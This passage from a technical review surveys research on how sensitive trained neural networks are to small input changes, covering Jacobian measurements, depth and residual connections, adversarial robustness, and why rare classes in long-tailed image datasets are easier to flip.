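Novak and colleagues measured how steeply the probabilities change in an average direction around a typical example, while Khromov and Singh measured how steeply the logits change in the worst direction at the steepest example. Both groups can be right if training makes the function steep between classes and leaves it flatter around most examples. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, Khromov and Singh found the steepest slopes near the decision boundaries.

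On real images, however, they found less contrast than this account suggests. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a ResNet18 was steepest, blended them into a million mixtures, and compared the slopes there with those across the training set. The slopes were larger at the mixtures, but by less than a factor of two. The softmax therefore probably explains much of the sharp drop in sensitivity that Novak and colleagues saw near training images, although the networks and datasets were different.

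Comparisons between trained networks agree better with Novak and colleagues. When Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, the slopes rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the data, then fell as width increased further. The test loss also rose and then fell. Shuffling some of the labels made networks steeper too, if they had enough capacity to memorise the shuffled labels. When too many labels were shuffled for a network's size, it became smoother again, presumably because it no longer fitted them.

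Theory does little to settle how slopes change during training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, calls the evolution of Lipschitz continuity during training an open problem. The framework it describes tracks an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, computed from the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input. For ResNet50, Khromov and Singh found that this kind of bound exceeded their lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude, so it could change a lot without a matching change in the network's actual sensitivity.

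### Language models respond in fewer directions

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. It studies the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer and to which each layer adds its result. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for three open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B. For OLMo, they compared the randomly initialized network with the trained one.

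The product of all the layers' Jacobians describes how the final vector responds to a small disturbance at the start. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise this product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a disturbance can have much effect. In OLMo, training reduced the effective rank from about 326 to about 42, out of 4,096 directions. In the trained Llama model it was 6.7.

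If the effective rank is r among d directions, the most-stretched direction grows at least √(d/r) times as much as a random one. For OLMo, this minimum ratio rises from 3.5 before training to 9.9 after it, and for Llama it is about 25. Training has therefore made these models' responses depend far more on the direction of a disturbance. But effective rank doesn't measure the overall size of the response, so these figures don't show that sensitivity fell. Fernando and Guitchounts also ran each layer on a single token (a word or part of a word), which leaves out disturbances that spread from one token to another.

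Another line of work measures sensitivity by counting the words or bits that can each change a transformer's answer when altered alone. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats functions with a high count as more complex. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) cites experiments in which transformers tended towards functions with low counts, and gives a theoretical reason. A transformer that computes a highly sensitive function, such as parity, must be at a very steep minimum of the loss, where slight changes to the weights ruin the fit. Gradient descent has trouble finding such minima and staying in them.

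Part of this stability comes from the architecture. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers favour insensitive functions. For long enough inputs, there are always some strings where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. The bias persisted after training in experiments, but the theory is unreliable at practical lengths. It predicts that transformers can't learn to output the first bit of a string, yet they learned to do so in the experiments.

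Low average sensitivity can also hide a strong dependence on a few words. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) observe this pattern in modern language models and propose perturbing all parts of the input at once instead of one token at a time.

Stability can also cause errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers that learn from inputs with some bits corrupted. The best rule for predicting labels from corrupted inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule, and transformers tend to learn the less sensitive one. They then get clean inputs wrong because they are too stable. Ignoring small changes therefore doesn't necessarily help a network generalise when its training inputs are noisier than the inputs it later receives.

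In language models, sensitivity is also only weakly linked to errors on single inputs. *False Fixed Points* (2025) reports tests that add Gaussian noise to the vectors representing the input words. In two small models, TinyLlama-1B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, confidently wrong answers were slightly less sensitive to the noise than confidently correct ones, with a difference within 2–3%. Larger models showed no clear gap across a twentyfold range of noise sizes.

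Stability under small numerical noise also does not guarantee stability under changes to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested language models on altered versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, and every model's performance varied with the alterations. Changes to the surface form of the prompt had the largest effect, and commercial frontier models were about as susceptible as the others. Rewording a question moves the input much further than faint noise does, and in directions that carry meaning in other contexts.

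## Whether deeper networks are more sensitive once trained

If layers multiply disturbances, a deeper network should be more sensitive, unless training makes each of its layers stretch disturbances less. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) reports that training does roughly this in small networks.

They measured the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average rate per layer at which the most-stretched small disturbance of a given input grows or shrinks. The exponent is the natural logarithm of the "total stretching" divided by the number of layers, where the total stretching is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer. For example, a total stretching of 20 over 10 layers gives an exponent of 0.30. A negative exponent means even the most-stretched disturbance shrinks.

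### Ridges along the decision boundary

The first task used 40,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating the two classes and target outputs of +1 and −1. Storm and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks of various widths and depths on 90% of the points, using a squared-error loss. All of the networks reached at least 98% accuracy, so differences between them aren't simply due to some failing to learn.

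In narrow, deep networks, the exponent was high along the circular boundary and low on either side of it. The most-stretched direction pointed across the boundary, so a small step over it changed the output a lot.

The same pattern appeared in an MNIST network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units, which reached 98.88% accuracy. The images formed one cluster per digit, with small or even negative exponents at the centres of the clusters and larger ones between them. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and the combined predictions of ten separately trained networks were less certain for them. Storm and colleagues also changed a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent rose as the image approached the boundary between the two classes and fell on the other side.

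In the circle task, the ridges became sharper as the researchers added layers. The total stretching on the ridges levelled off, but the second singular value kept shrinking exponentially. The extra layers therefore concentrated the network's sensitivity in one direction without making it much more sensitive in that direction.

### Why the stretching levels off

Storm and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the spacing of the data. The output has to change by 2, from −1 to +1, between neighbouring training points of different classes. If such points are 0.01 apart, the average slope across the gap must be 200, however many layers the network has.

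Suppose the hidden layers supply all of this slope and no more. The exponent is then ln 200 divided by the number of layers, so it falls as 1/L, where L is the number of layers:

| Hidden layers | Exponent | Average stretch per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

If the 50-layer network had kept the stretch of 2.89 per layer, its total stretching would be about 10²³ instead of 200.

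Two other results support this explanation. The stretching levelled off at a higher value when the training points were packed more densely, as expected if the gaps between them matter. Training also largely removed the effect of the starting weights. Storm and colleagues started networks with 8 layers of 50 units from weights that slightly shrank, preserved or slightly stretched disturbances. In all three cases, the exponents after training were centred around zero, with positive values on the ridges and negative ones elsewhere.

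Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of depth after training still depended on the starting weights. Width may explain part of the disagreement, because they also studied very wide networks, whose weights can stay close to their starting values during training.

The spacing argument sets a minimum slope, but a network can still jump much more steeply somewhere inside the gap. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, analyse a case in which the data determine the slope exactly. Each of their two classes is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, and the centres are a distance d apart. Because the clouds overlap, the best possible classifier must output the true probability of each class at every point. After cross-entropy training, the logit of an optimal network therefore has slope d/σ² everywhere, and its probability has a quarter of that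 slope at the boundary. The exponent is the logarithm of the slope divided by the depth, so depth affects it only through that division.

In the paper's example, the exact peak slope of the probability was 0.5, and a trained network with one hidden layer of four units reached an average of 0.507. This confirms the slope for one shallow network, but the experiment didn't test the 1/L rule here, which is a mathematical consequence.

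Classes of real images overlap much less. If a network can separate its training images perfectly, larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss, so no finite slope is optimal. The slope then also depends on how long training lasts and on anything that limits the size of the weights.

### What the hidden layers leave out

Storm and colleagues measured the exponents only up to the last hidden layer, but the final layer can discard some of the stretching before it or add more. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden units, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and an output that uses only the first. Moving from the decision boundary at x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 1 increases the stretching in the hidden layer from 1.01 to 2.04, while the part that affects the output falls from 1 to 0.42.

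This also happens in networks not designed as counterexamples. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network on "two moons", a standard set of points in two interlocking crescents. At 19% of the test points they assessed, the hidden layers stretched disturbances more than at the nearest point on the boundary.

In the circle task, the ridges faded as the layers became wider, and in very wide networks the exponent was nearly the same everywhere. Storm and colleagues suggest that a wide network spreads its inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer can separate the classes by itself. To check this, they fixed the weights of two hidden layers at random values and trained only the output layer. The error fell as width increased, although training the whole network still gave better results.

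However, a wide network's output must also go from −1 to +1 across the same gap. If the hidden layers don't produce the necessary slope, the final layer has to produce it. The missing ridge therefore doesn't show that wide networks are less sensitive.

Even at the output, sensitivity need not peak at the boundary. In the Gaussian example, the slope of the logit is the same everywhere. For three such classes equally far apart, Panahi and colleagues prove that the total stretching of the probabilities can have a local minimum on the boundary. This happens near the point where all three classes meet, when the two leading classes each have a probability below about 0.38.

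### Layers that stretch the same disturbance

The total stretching depends on how much each layer stretches a disturbance and on how closely the stretched disturbance lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose two layers each triple the length of a disturbance in one direction and halve it in all others. A disturbance that the first layer triples grows ninefold in total if it comes out along the direction that the second layer triples, but only 1.5-fold if it comes out at a right angle to that direction.

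In *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, Lowell and Kastner (2024) measured both effects while training 368 networks, each with 6 layers and a width of 512, on images, heart recordings and sentences. They split the squared worst-case response into several factors, including one for the most each layer can stretch its input and one for alignment between layers. During training, the first grew at most 3.9-fold and the second up to 29-fold, which correspond to about 2-fold and 5.4-fold in the response itself. Training therefore made the networks sensitive mainly by aligning the layers' directions, which strongly amplified disturbances in a narrow set of input directions.

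Peak alignment also rose with the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10 with a cross-entropy loss, the fitted curve implies that doubling the data multiplies peak alignment by about 1.4. Lowell and Kastner suspect that larger datasets lead to more complicated decision boundaries. Smaller gaps between examples of different classes would have the same effect, which is consistent with what Storm and colleagues saw when they packed points more densely.

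These networks probably show more alignment than ordinary ones, because Lowell and Kastner trained them with a method that follows the slope of the loss very closely. Ordinary gradient descent becomes unstable when the loss curves too sharply, which limits how far alignment can go. All of their networks had the same depth, so the experiment can't show whether deeper networks align more.

Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, offer a reason why deeper networks might be more sensitive once trained. They model a ReLU network as a product of random matrices with some units switched off in each layer. The largest singular values then grow at different rates per layer, so the ratios between them increase exponentially with depth. Haas and colleagues also prove that when one direction dominates strongly enough, the main directions of the matrix products line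 up.

This happens more slowly in wider networks. If half of the n units in each layer are on, their formula implies that the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every n layers. Sixteen layers of 20 units would more than halve the ratio, while sixteen layers of 1,000 units would reduce it by less than 2%. This fits the observation that ridges are clearest in narrow, deep networks. But the proof covers random weights, and Haas and colleagues only argue informally that the mechanism also shapes training.

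### Residual connections

Many deep networks have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block only computes a correction. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) trained residual image classifiers, most with 16 blocks, on five datasets and measured the Jacobian of each block's correction at training images. The blocks' main directions were unrelated before training but lined up afterward. In the later blocks of the trained networks, the largest singular value of block i's Jacobian was about 1/i.

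If this pattern held exactly in every block, block i would multiply a disturbance by 1 + 1/i. The product over L blocks is L + 1, or 17 for 16 blocks and 51 for 50. Sensitivity near training images would then grow in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. Even this growth may have little effect on predictions. Li and Papyan also found that the internal representation of an image moves in equal steps along a straight line, so the signal grows at about the same rate as the disturbance.

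On the decision boundary, by contrast, they observed exponential growth from block to block. The total stretching can still be the same at any depth if each block of a deeper network stretches less. For example, 10 blocks that each stretch by a factor of 1.70 and 50 blocks that each stretch by a factor of 1.11 both give a total of about 200.

When Li and Papyan removed the residual connections, the alignment disappeared. This seems to contradict Lowell and Kastner's results in networks without such connections, but the two pairs tested different things. Li and Papyan checked whether all blocks share the same main directions. Lowell and Kastner only checked whether each layer passes disturbances on in a direction that the next layer stretches, and that direction can differ from layer to layer.

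Larger residual networks also show little sign of sensitivity growing exponentially with depth. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that ResNet152, which has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet18, was only marginally more susceptible to disturbances. Further experiments showed growth closer to logarithmic than exponential. The result doesn't extend to deep networks without residual connections, which are hard to train. Li and Papyan had to use 8 blocks for their comparison without these connections because their 16-block networks failed to learn.

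### Training networks to have smaller exponents

If large exponents make a network fragile, penalising them during training should make it less fragile. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) tried this in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* with neural differential equations, in which an input moves continuously for a fixed time under learned rules. A residual network approximates this motion in separate steps.

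Kuehn and Wöhrer trained two models of this kind on the two-moons data, each with a running time of 10 units. Ridges of high exponents again followed the decision boundaries, though not exactly, because the exponents leave out the final layer. They then penalised exponents above 0.05. Applying the penalty to the whole running time barely changed the boundary in either model. In the first model, the penalty lowered the exponents almost everywhere, but the final layer compensated.

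Penalising only the early part of the motion had more effect, widening the band of inputs for which the model's confidence stayed close to 50%. Both models still separated the classes. Kuehn and Wöhrer regard this as an improvement in robustness, since a model with low confidence near its boundary makes fewer confident mistakes and attacks may be easier to detect. But widening the band doesn't by itself move the boundary further from the data, so the flip rate could stay the same.

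Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned their two-moons network to concentrate its stretching near the boundary. Accuracy stayed at 96.96%, and the median distance to the boundary, estimated from the logit and its slope, rose from 0.95 to 2.18. However, the fine-tuning also penalised logit changes to keep the boundary in place. If the boundary hardly moved, the true distances hardly changed either, and the estimates rose because the logit's slope became flatter away from the boundary.

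### Comparisons of shallow and deep networks

No experiment can vary depth while keeping everything else constant. Adding layers of the same width to a fully connected network adds weights, and keeping the number of weights fixed requires narrower layers. Going from 4 to 16 layers, for example, means roughly halving the width. Changing the depth can also change the network's accuracy and the training time needed to reach it.

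Some early measurements suggested that depth reduces sensitivity. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* reports that the average boundary distance of convolutional networks rose as the number of hidden layers increased from one to three, though the third layer added little. The width (number of feature maps) of a network with one hidden layer made hardly any difference. Two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, had the same average distance on ImageNet after normalisation.

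The clearest evidence that depth makes trained networks more vulnerable comes from network intrusion detection, where classifiers look for attacks in records of computer traffic. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares this task with MNIST, using an attack that takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. Depth had little effect on MNIST, but deeper intrusion detectors were easier to fool. The proposed explanation is that images have so many dimensions that even shallow networks are already vulnerable, so adding depth makes little difference. However, the deeper networks also had more parameters, so depth itself may not be the cause.

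*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) found the same trend in intrusion detectors, using three attacks and at every size of disturbance tested. All three attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they can fail when that gradient is almost zero, even if the input is close to the decision boundary. The success rates therefore show that deeper detectors are easier to attack this way, but not that their boundaries are closer.

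Matching networks on accuracy can leave them with different amounts of training, which can itself affect stability. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), fully connected networks with 4 or 8 layers were generally more stable when they were wider, but the stability of the 8-layer networks on MNIST at first fell as width increased. The researchers had stopped training at 99% training accuracy, which took the narrowest networks up to seven passes through the data and the widest only two. When all the networks trained for the same time, stability rose with width throughout. A comparison of depths at equal accuracy could mislead in the same way if deep and shallow networks learn at different speeds.

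Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, also shows no sign of exponential harm from depth. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports training networks of equal width and depths 2, 4 and 6 this way on 1,000 MNIST images. The gap between training and test accuracy didn't grow dramatically with depth. This is only indirect evidence about sensitivity, because a network can have a small gap and still be easy to fool on both sets of images.

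*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) comes closer to separating depth from size, with a larger comparison of 125 adversarially trained residual networks that process CIFAR-10 images in three successive stages. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robustness varied by about 6% depending on how the layers were divided among the stages. The five most robust had a depth of only 1 or 3 in the last stage, and the best two had 9 blocks in the first. Adding layers to the first two stages improved robustness, but adding them to the last did not, so total depth is a poor predictor of robustness.

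## Whether rare classes are more sensitive in practice

Most comparisons of shallow and deep networks average over all classes, which hides any difference between common and rare ones. A small calculation shows how a perturbation can more easily change the predicted class of inputs from rare classes, even when the classifier's function is no steeper around them.

### A rare class with the same slope

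Suppose each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 that is centred at −2 for one class and +2 for the other. If each class supplies half the data, the boundary that makes the fewest errors is at 0, a distance of 2 from either centre.

Now let the class at +2 supply only 1% of the data. At input x, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the rare class is 4x − ln 99, so the best boundary moves to (ln 99)/4, or 1.15. It lies 0.85 from the rare class's centre and 3.15 from the common one's. The last column below gives the share of correctly classified inputs that an adversary can flip by shifting them up to 0.5:

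| Class | Share of data | Distance from centre to boundary | Errors without disturbance | Correct inputs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, when balanced | 50% | 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Common | 99% | 3.15 | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| Rare | 1% | 0.85 | 20% | 21% |

Correctly classified members of the rare class flip about 60 times as often as those of the common class, entirely because the decision boundary is closer to the rare class. The log-odds have a slope of 4 everywhere, so their Jacobian would show no difference between the classes. The Jacobian of the probabilities would be about 9,000 times larger at the rare class's centre than at the common class's, because softmax is nearly flat where predictions are confident.

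### Experiments on long-tailed images

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have many more examples than the rest. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) began the study of adversarial attacks on networks trained on such data. It used long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, with a ratio of 50, and CIFAR-100, with a ratio of 10. In the usual construction, each class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, so CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50 runs from 5,000 aeroplanes down to 100 trucks. The test set has the same number of examples in every class.

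Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. The attacks here may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. PGD takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss. AutoAttack combines several methods and is more reliable. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' normally trained network had a clean accuracy of 77% and a robust accuracy of zero. Comparing classes at this attack size therefore requires adversarial training, which gives the network some robustness.

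With adversarial training, both accuracies fell from common classes to rare ones. The training also cost rare classes more clean accuracy than common ones.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give more recent figures for a wide residual network. They report averages over all classes and over the 80% of classes with the fewest examples, from which the averages for the most common 20% follow. These are the results for basic adversarial training, with robust accuracy measured under PGD:

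| Dataset and ratio | Common classes: clean, robust | Rare classes: clean, robust | Correct images that flip: common | Correct images that flip: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 96%, 78% | 69%, 24% | 19% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 93%, 82% | 40%, 11% | 12% | 73% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 | 61%, 25% | 46%, 18% | 60% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | 62%, 27% | 27%, 9% | 57% | 65% |

Robust accuracy alone exaggerates how sensitive rare classes are, because images that the network gets wrong even without an attack also lower it. Wu and colleagues point out that robust accuracy equals clean accuracy minus the share of images that the network classifies correctly until the attack flips them. The last two columns correct for these existing errors by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy and subtracting the result from 1.

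On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 50, robust accuracy is almost three times as high for common classes as for rare ones. Most of this gap comes from a difference in clean accuracy, since among images the network classifies correctly, perturbation flips 57% in common classes and 65% in rare ones. On CIFAR-10, the gap remains large even among correctly classified images, but the common group there always consists of aeroplanes and cars, which may be easier to defend regardless of how common they are.

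Comparing two ratios on the same dataset avoids that problem, because each class stays in its group. When the ratio increases tenfold, the share of rare-class images that flip rises by 8 or 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 on CIFAR-100, while the share for common classes falls. Class frequency seems to affect sensitivity, but much less than the differences in robust accuracy suggest.

### Why adversarial training can hurt rare classes more

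*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) analyses a version of the two-Gaussian problem with any number of dimensions. It proves that the classifier with the lowest overall error under attack has a higher error under attack on the rare class than the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

The one-dimensional example shows why. An adversary who can shift every input by 0.5 in effect moves the centres from −2 and +2 to −1.5 and +1.5. The log-odds then have a slope of 3 instead of 4, so each step towards the rare class adds less evidence for it. The boundary has to move further before that evidence outweighs the 99-to-1 odds, to (ln 99)/3, or 1.53:

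| Training | Boundary | Rare-class errors under attack | Common-class errors under attack | All errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.15 | 36% | 0.40% | 0.76% |
| Adversarial | 1.53 | 51% | 0.12% | 0.63% |

Adversarial training lowers the total error, as intended, by allowing more error on rare inputs to reduce it on common ones, which make up nearly all the data.

Cho and colleagues also compared normal and adversarial training on long-tailed CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 2/255. The adversarially trained networks had higher robust accuracy overall but lower robust accuracy on the rarest class, as the theorem predicts. This result probably depends on the size of the attack. At 8/255, Wu and colleagues' normally trained network had no robust accuracy in any class, so adversarial training could hardly have lowered it.

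The theorem doesn't account for this because the optimal classifiers in its model differ only in where the boundary lies. In a real network, adversarial training also changes which image features the network uses, and this can help every class.

### Moving the boundary back

If an off-centre boundary makes rare classes fragile, moving it back should help. Balanced softmax does this by adding the logarithm of each class's number of training examples to that class's logit during training and omitting it at test time. In the Gaussian example, the added term accounts for the ln 99, so the boundary returns to 0.

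Wu and colleagues applied a similar correction to a trained network by subtracting a multiple of the logarithm of the class size from each logit. Subtracting constants does not change the Jacobian of the logits. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.3%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 28.2% to 30.5%. Small perturbations could still change the prediction for most of the newly correct images, presumably because the boundary had moved only just past them.

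*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) found that balanced softmax alone did about as well as RoBal, Wu and colleagues' more complicated method. Both reached about 70% clean accuracy and 29.5% robust accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10.

Cho and colleagues combined balanced softmax with a "teacher" network. They trained the teacher adversarially on a class-balanced sample, then trained a second network to match both the labels and the teacher's outputs. The table compares this method with basic adversarial training. The ratio is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for the other two datasets. "Rare" means trucks in CIFAR-10, the 10 rarest classes in CIFAR-100, and the 20 rarest of 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet.

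| Dataset | Training | All classes: clean, robust | Rare classes: clean, robust | Correct images that flip: all | Correct images that flip: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | basic | 52.7%, 29.3% | 12.7%, 1.0% | 44% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | with teacher | 70.8%, 38.9% | 73.8%, 36.9% | 45% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | basic | 42.7%, 17.3% | 20.4%, 7.7% | 59% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | with teacher | 46.1%, 22.4% | 38.9%, 17.9% | 51% | 54% |
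| Tiny-ImageNet | basic | 34.9%, 14.2% | 15.8%, 5.4% | 59% | 66% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | with teacher | 38.4%, 17.0% | 36.6%, 16.0% | 56% | 56% |

After the correction, the share of correctly classified truck images that flip fell from 92% to 50%, close to the average for all classes. The trucks' high sensitivity was therefore not an unavoidable result of being rare. On CIFAR-100, the rare classes were close to the average before the correction, so the method mainly improved their clean accuracy.

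The robust accuracies in this table come from PGD, which can give misleading results when a method changes the scale of the logits. When Wu and colleagues divided each class's last-layer weights by a power of the class size, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 39.1% under PGD but stayed at 28.2% under AutoAttack. The apparent gain arose because the rescaling weakened PGD, which chooses its direction using softmax probabilities, and these depend on logit scale.

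RobustLT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also moves the boundary, but by using larger disturbances for rare classes than for common ones during adversarial training. It increases all disturbances gradually from zero. In a two-class linear model, they show that the rare class does worse exactly when the classifier's constant term favours the common class. Choosing suitable disturbances for the two classes brings that term to zero.

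At a ratio of 5, the one-dimensional example satisfies Zhang and colleagues' condition if the disturbance is 1.12 for the rare class and zero for the common one. At a ratio of 99, no disturbances satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their formula for the disturbance sizes depends on the linear classifier and Gaussian data, and they rely only on the general rule that rarer classes need larger disturbances.

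They also added RobustLT to a network that already used balanced softmax and altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, robust accuracy in the rarest 80% of classes rose from 26.4% to 32.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.9%. Moving the boundary away from rare classes would normally raise both, so the method must have had another effect, probably making the network less sensitive around the images it classifies correctly.

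### Too few examples

A rare class also has few training images, so a network can memorise them without learning what other members of the class look like. Wu and colleagues tried to separate this effect from imbalance by training on a balanced dataset with the same total number of images as the long-tailed one. Training on this smaller balanced dataset gave lower accuracy in every class than training on the full dataset. Only the long-tailed dataset produced a steep decline from common to rare classes, and its common classes were more robust than after training on balanced data.

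This comparison tests a milder shortage of data than rare classes face. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the long-tailed CIFAR-10 has about 14,000 images, so a balanced dataset of the same size has about 1,400 per class, while the long-tailed one has only 100 images of trucks, its rarest class.

The teacher network of Cho and colleagues provides a closer test. They built its balanced CIFAR-100 sample from the long-tailed dataset by repeating images of rare classes and leaving out images of common ones, so the rare classes gained no new images. On the ten rarest classes, the teacher still had a clean accuracy of 34.6% and a robust accuracy of 14.1%, compared with 20.4% and 7.7% for basic adversarial training on the long-tailed data. The teacher's averages over all classes were only slightly higher, at 35.7% and 14.9%.

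Much of rare classes' disadvantage therefore came from their share of the training data, not from a lack of different images. The comparison isn't perfect, because the teacher trained for 30 passes through its data instead of 100. The gap also closed partly because the other classes got worse.

A shortage of training images still lowers accuracy and robustness after balanced softmax has corrected the decision boundary. In Yue and colleagues' experiments with this method on CIFAR-10, raising the imbalance ratio from 10 to 100 lowered clean accuracy from 73.3% to 62.0% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.1% to 28.0%. The share of correctly classified images that the attack flipped rose from 47% to 55%. The higher ratio leaves 50 training images of trucks instead of 500, and about 12,400 training images in total instead of 20,400.

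Yue and colleagues used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotations and colour shifts to training images. It raised robust accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points at the four ratios they tested. Most of the 14 kinds of change did not help when used alone, but robustness rose as the random selection included more kinds. This supports their explanation that the network benefits from more diverse examples.

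Long training also lowers robust accuracy more for rare classes, as we would expect if the network were memorising training examples. With balanced softmax, Cho and colleagues measured a robust accuracy for trucks, a rare class, of 22.0% at the best point in training and 8.7% at the end. The average over all classes fell much less, from 35.9% to 29.4%.

### Classes that are hard at any frequency

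Classes also differ in sensitivity when they have the same number of examples. When Wu and colleagues trained a network adversarially on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was lowest for birds, cats and deer. Images of these three classes were also more scattered under attack than images of other classes in a two-dimensional map of the network's internal representations.

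Such differences can outweigh class frequency. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, Yue and colleagues found that cats were still the least robust class, even though the dataset has about 1,360 images of cats and only 100 of trucks. This ranking probably applies to networks with a corrected boundary, since trucks had only 1% robust accuracy under Cho and colleagues' basic adversarial training.

Differences in difficulty between classes distort the comparison of common and rare groups in CIFAR-10. The usual way of making some classes rare keeps the original class order, so aeroplanes and cars are always the most common, and birds, cats and deer always fall in the rarest 80%. Rotating the order, so that every class is common in some training runs and rare in others, would separate a class's difficulty from its frequency.

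Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) looked at boundary distances directly in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*. They used a search method called DeepFool to find small disturbances that changed the predicted class of 20 images from each of 825 ImageNet classes. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current input, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the class changes. In both AlexNet and VGG-19, images of the same class tended to need disturbances of similar size, relative to the length of the image vector.

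Class frequency is unlikely to explain this clustering, because most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images. Some of the clustering may come from the images themselves. Maheshwari and colleagues note that images of one class often share features such as pixel colour, which affect the length of the image vector and so the relative size of the disturbance.

### Minority collapse

The last layer of a classifier computes each class's logit from a separate vector of weights. In 2021, Cong Fang and colleagues used a simplified model of training to predict that strong imbalance makes the vectors of rare classes merge, an effect they called minority collapse. If two rare classes, such as trucks and ships, have identical vectors, the difference between their logits is the same for every image, so the network can't tell them apart.

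When the decision boundary has moved towards the rare classes, the network mistakes rare classes for common ones, such as trucks for cars. Minority collapse instead makes it confuse rare classes with one another. Subtracting a class-specific constant from each logit can correct the boundary but can't undo a collapse, because it would only change which of the merged classes the network assigns to all the disputed images.

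A partial collapse does not necessarily make predictions easier to flip. If the difference between two classes' weight vectors shrinks by half, the biases are zero and the hidden layers stay the same, the boundary between them stays in place, as it does when all the logits are rescaled. The main harm comes from a complete or nearly complete merger, which reduces accuracy even on unperturbed inputs.

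Wu and colleagues found that these vectors become shorter towards the rare classes. Shorter vectors can move the boundary, but they can still point in different directions, so their length is not evidence that they have merged. The network's accuracy also rules out a large merger. If the vectors of the five rarest CIFAR-10 classes had merged, the network could have classified at most one of those five classes correctly, and its average accuracy could not have exceeded 60%. It reached 74.3% when Wu and colleagues corrected only the boundary after training.

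### Class frequency and class volume

The long-tailed experiments change class frequency, while Ruffini's argument and small-set expansion are about class volume. Changing frequency can also change volume. In the Gaussian example, lowering the rare class's frequency from 50% to 1% shrinks the region the classifier assigns to it from 50% to 40% of the inputs between −6 and +6. Training on long-tailed images may similarly shrink a network's regions for rare classes, so an apparent effect of frequency could partly be an effect of volume.

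None of these experiments varies class volume and class frequency independently, or compares Jacobian norms or boundary distances between correctly classified images of common and rare classes. The closest substitute is the share of correctly classified images whose predicted label changes under an attack of fixed size. This share measures worst-case sensitivity, so it doesn't show whether random noise affects rare classes more.

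Artificial data could separate a class's frequency from its volume. For example, researchers could train networks on 20-bit strings to recognise either an AND of three bits, which has a volume of one in eight, or an AND of ten bits, which has a volume of one in 1,024. In each case, the class could make up either 50% or 1% of the training set.

If the network learned the rule perfectly, flipping one random bit would move an input out of the larger class 15% of the time and out of the smaller class 50% of the time, regardless of each class's share of the training data. If these rates changed when only the training shares changed, the difference would be an effect of class frequency.

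## Whether disturbances inside a network spread or fade

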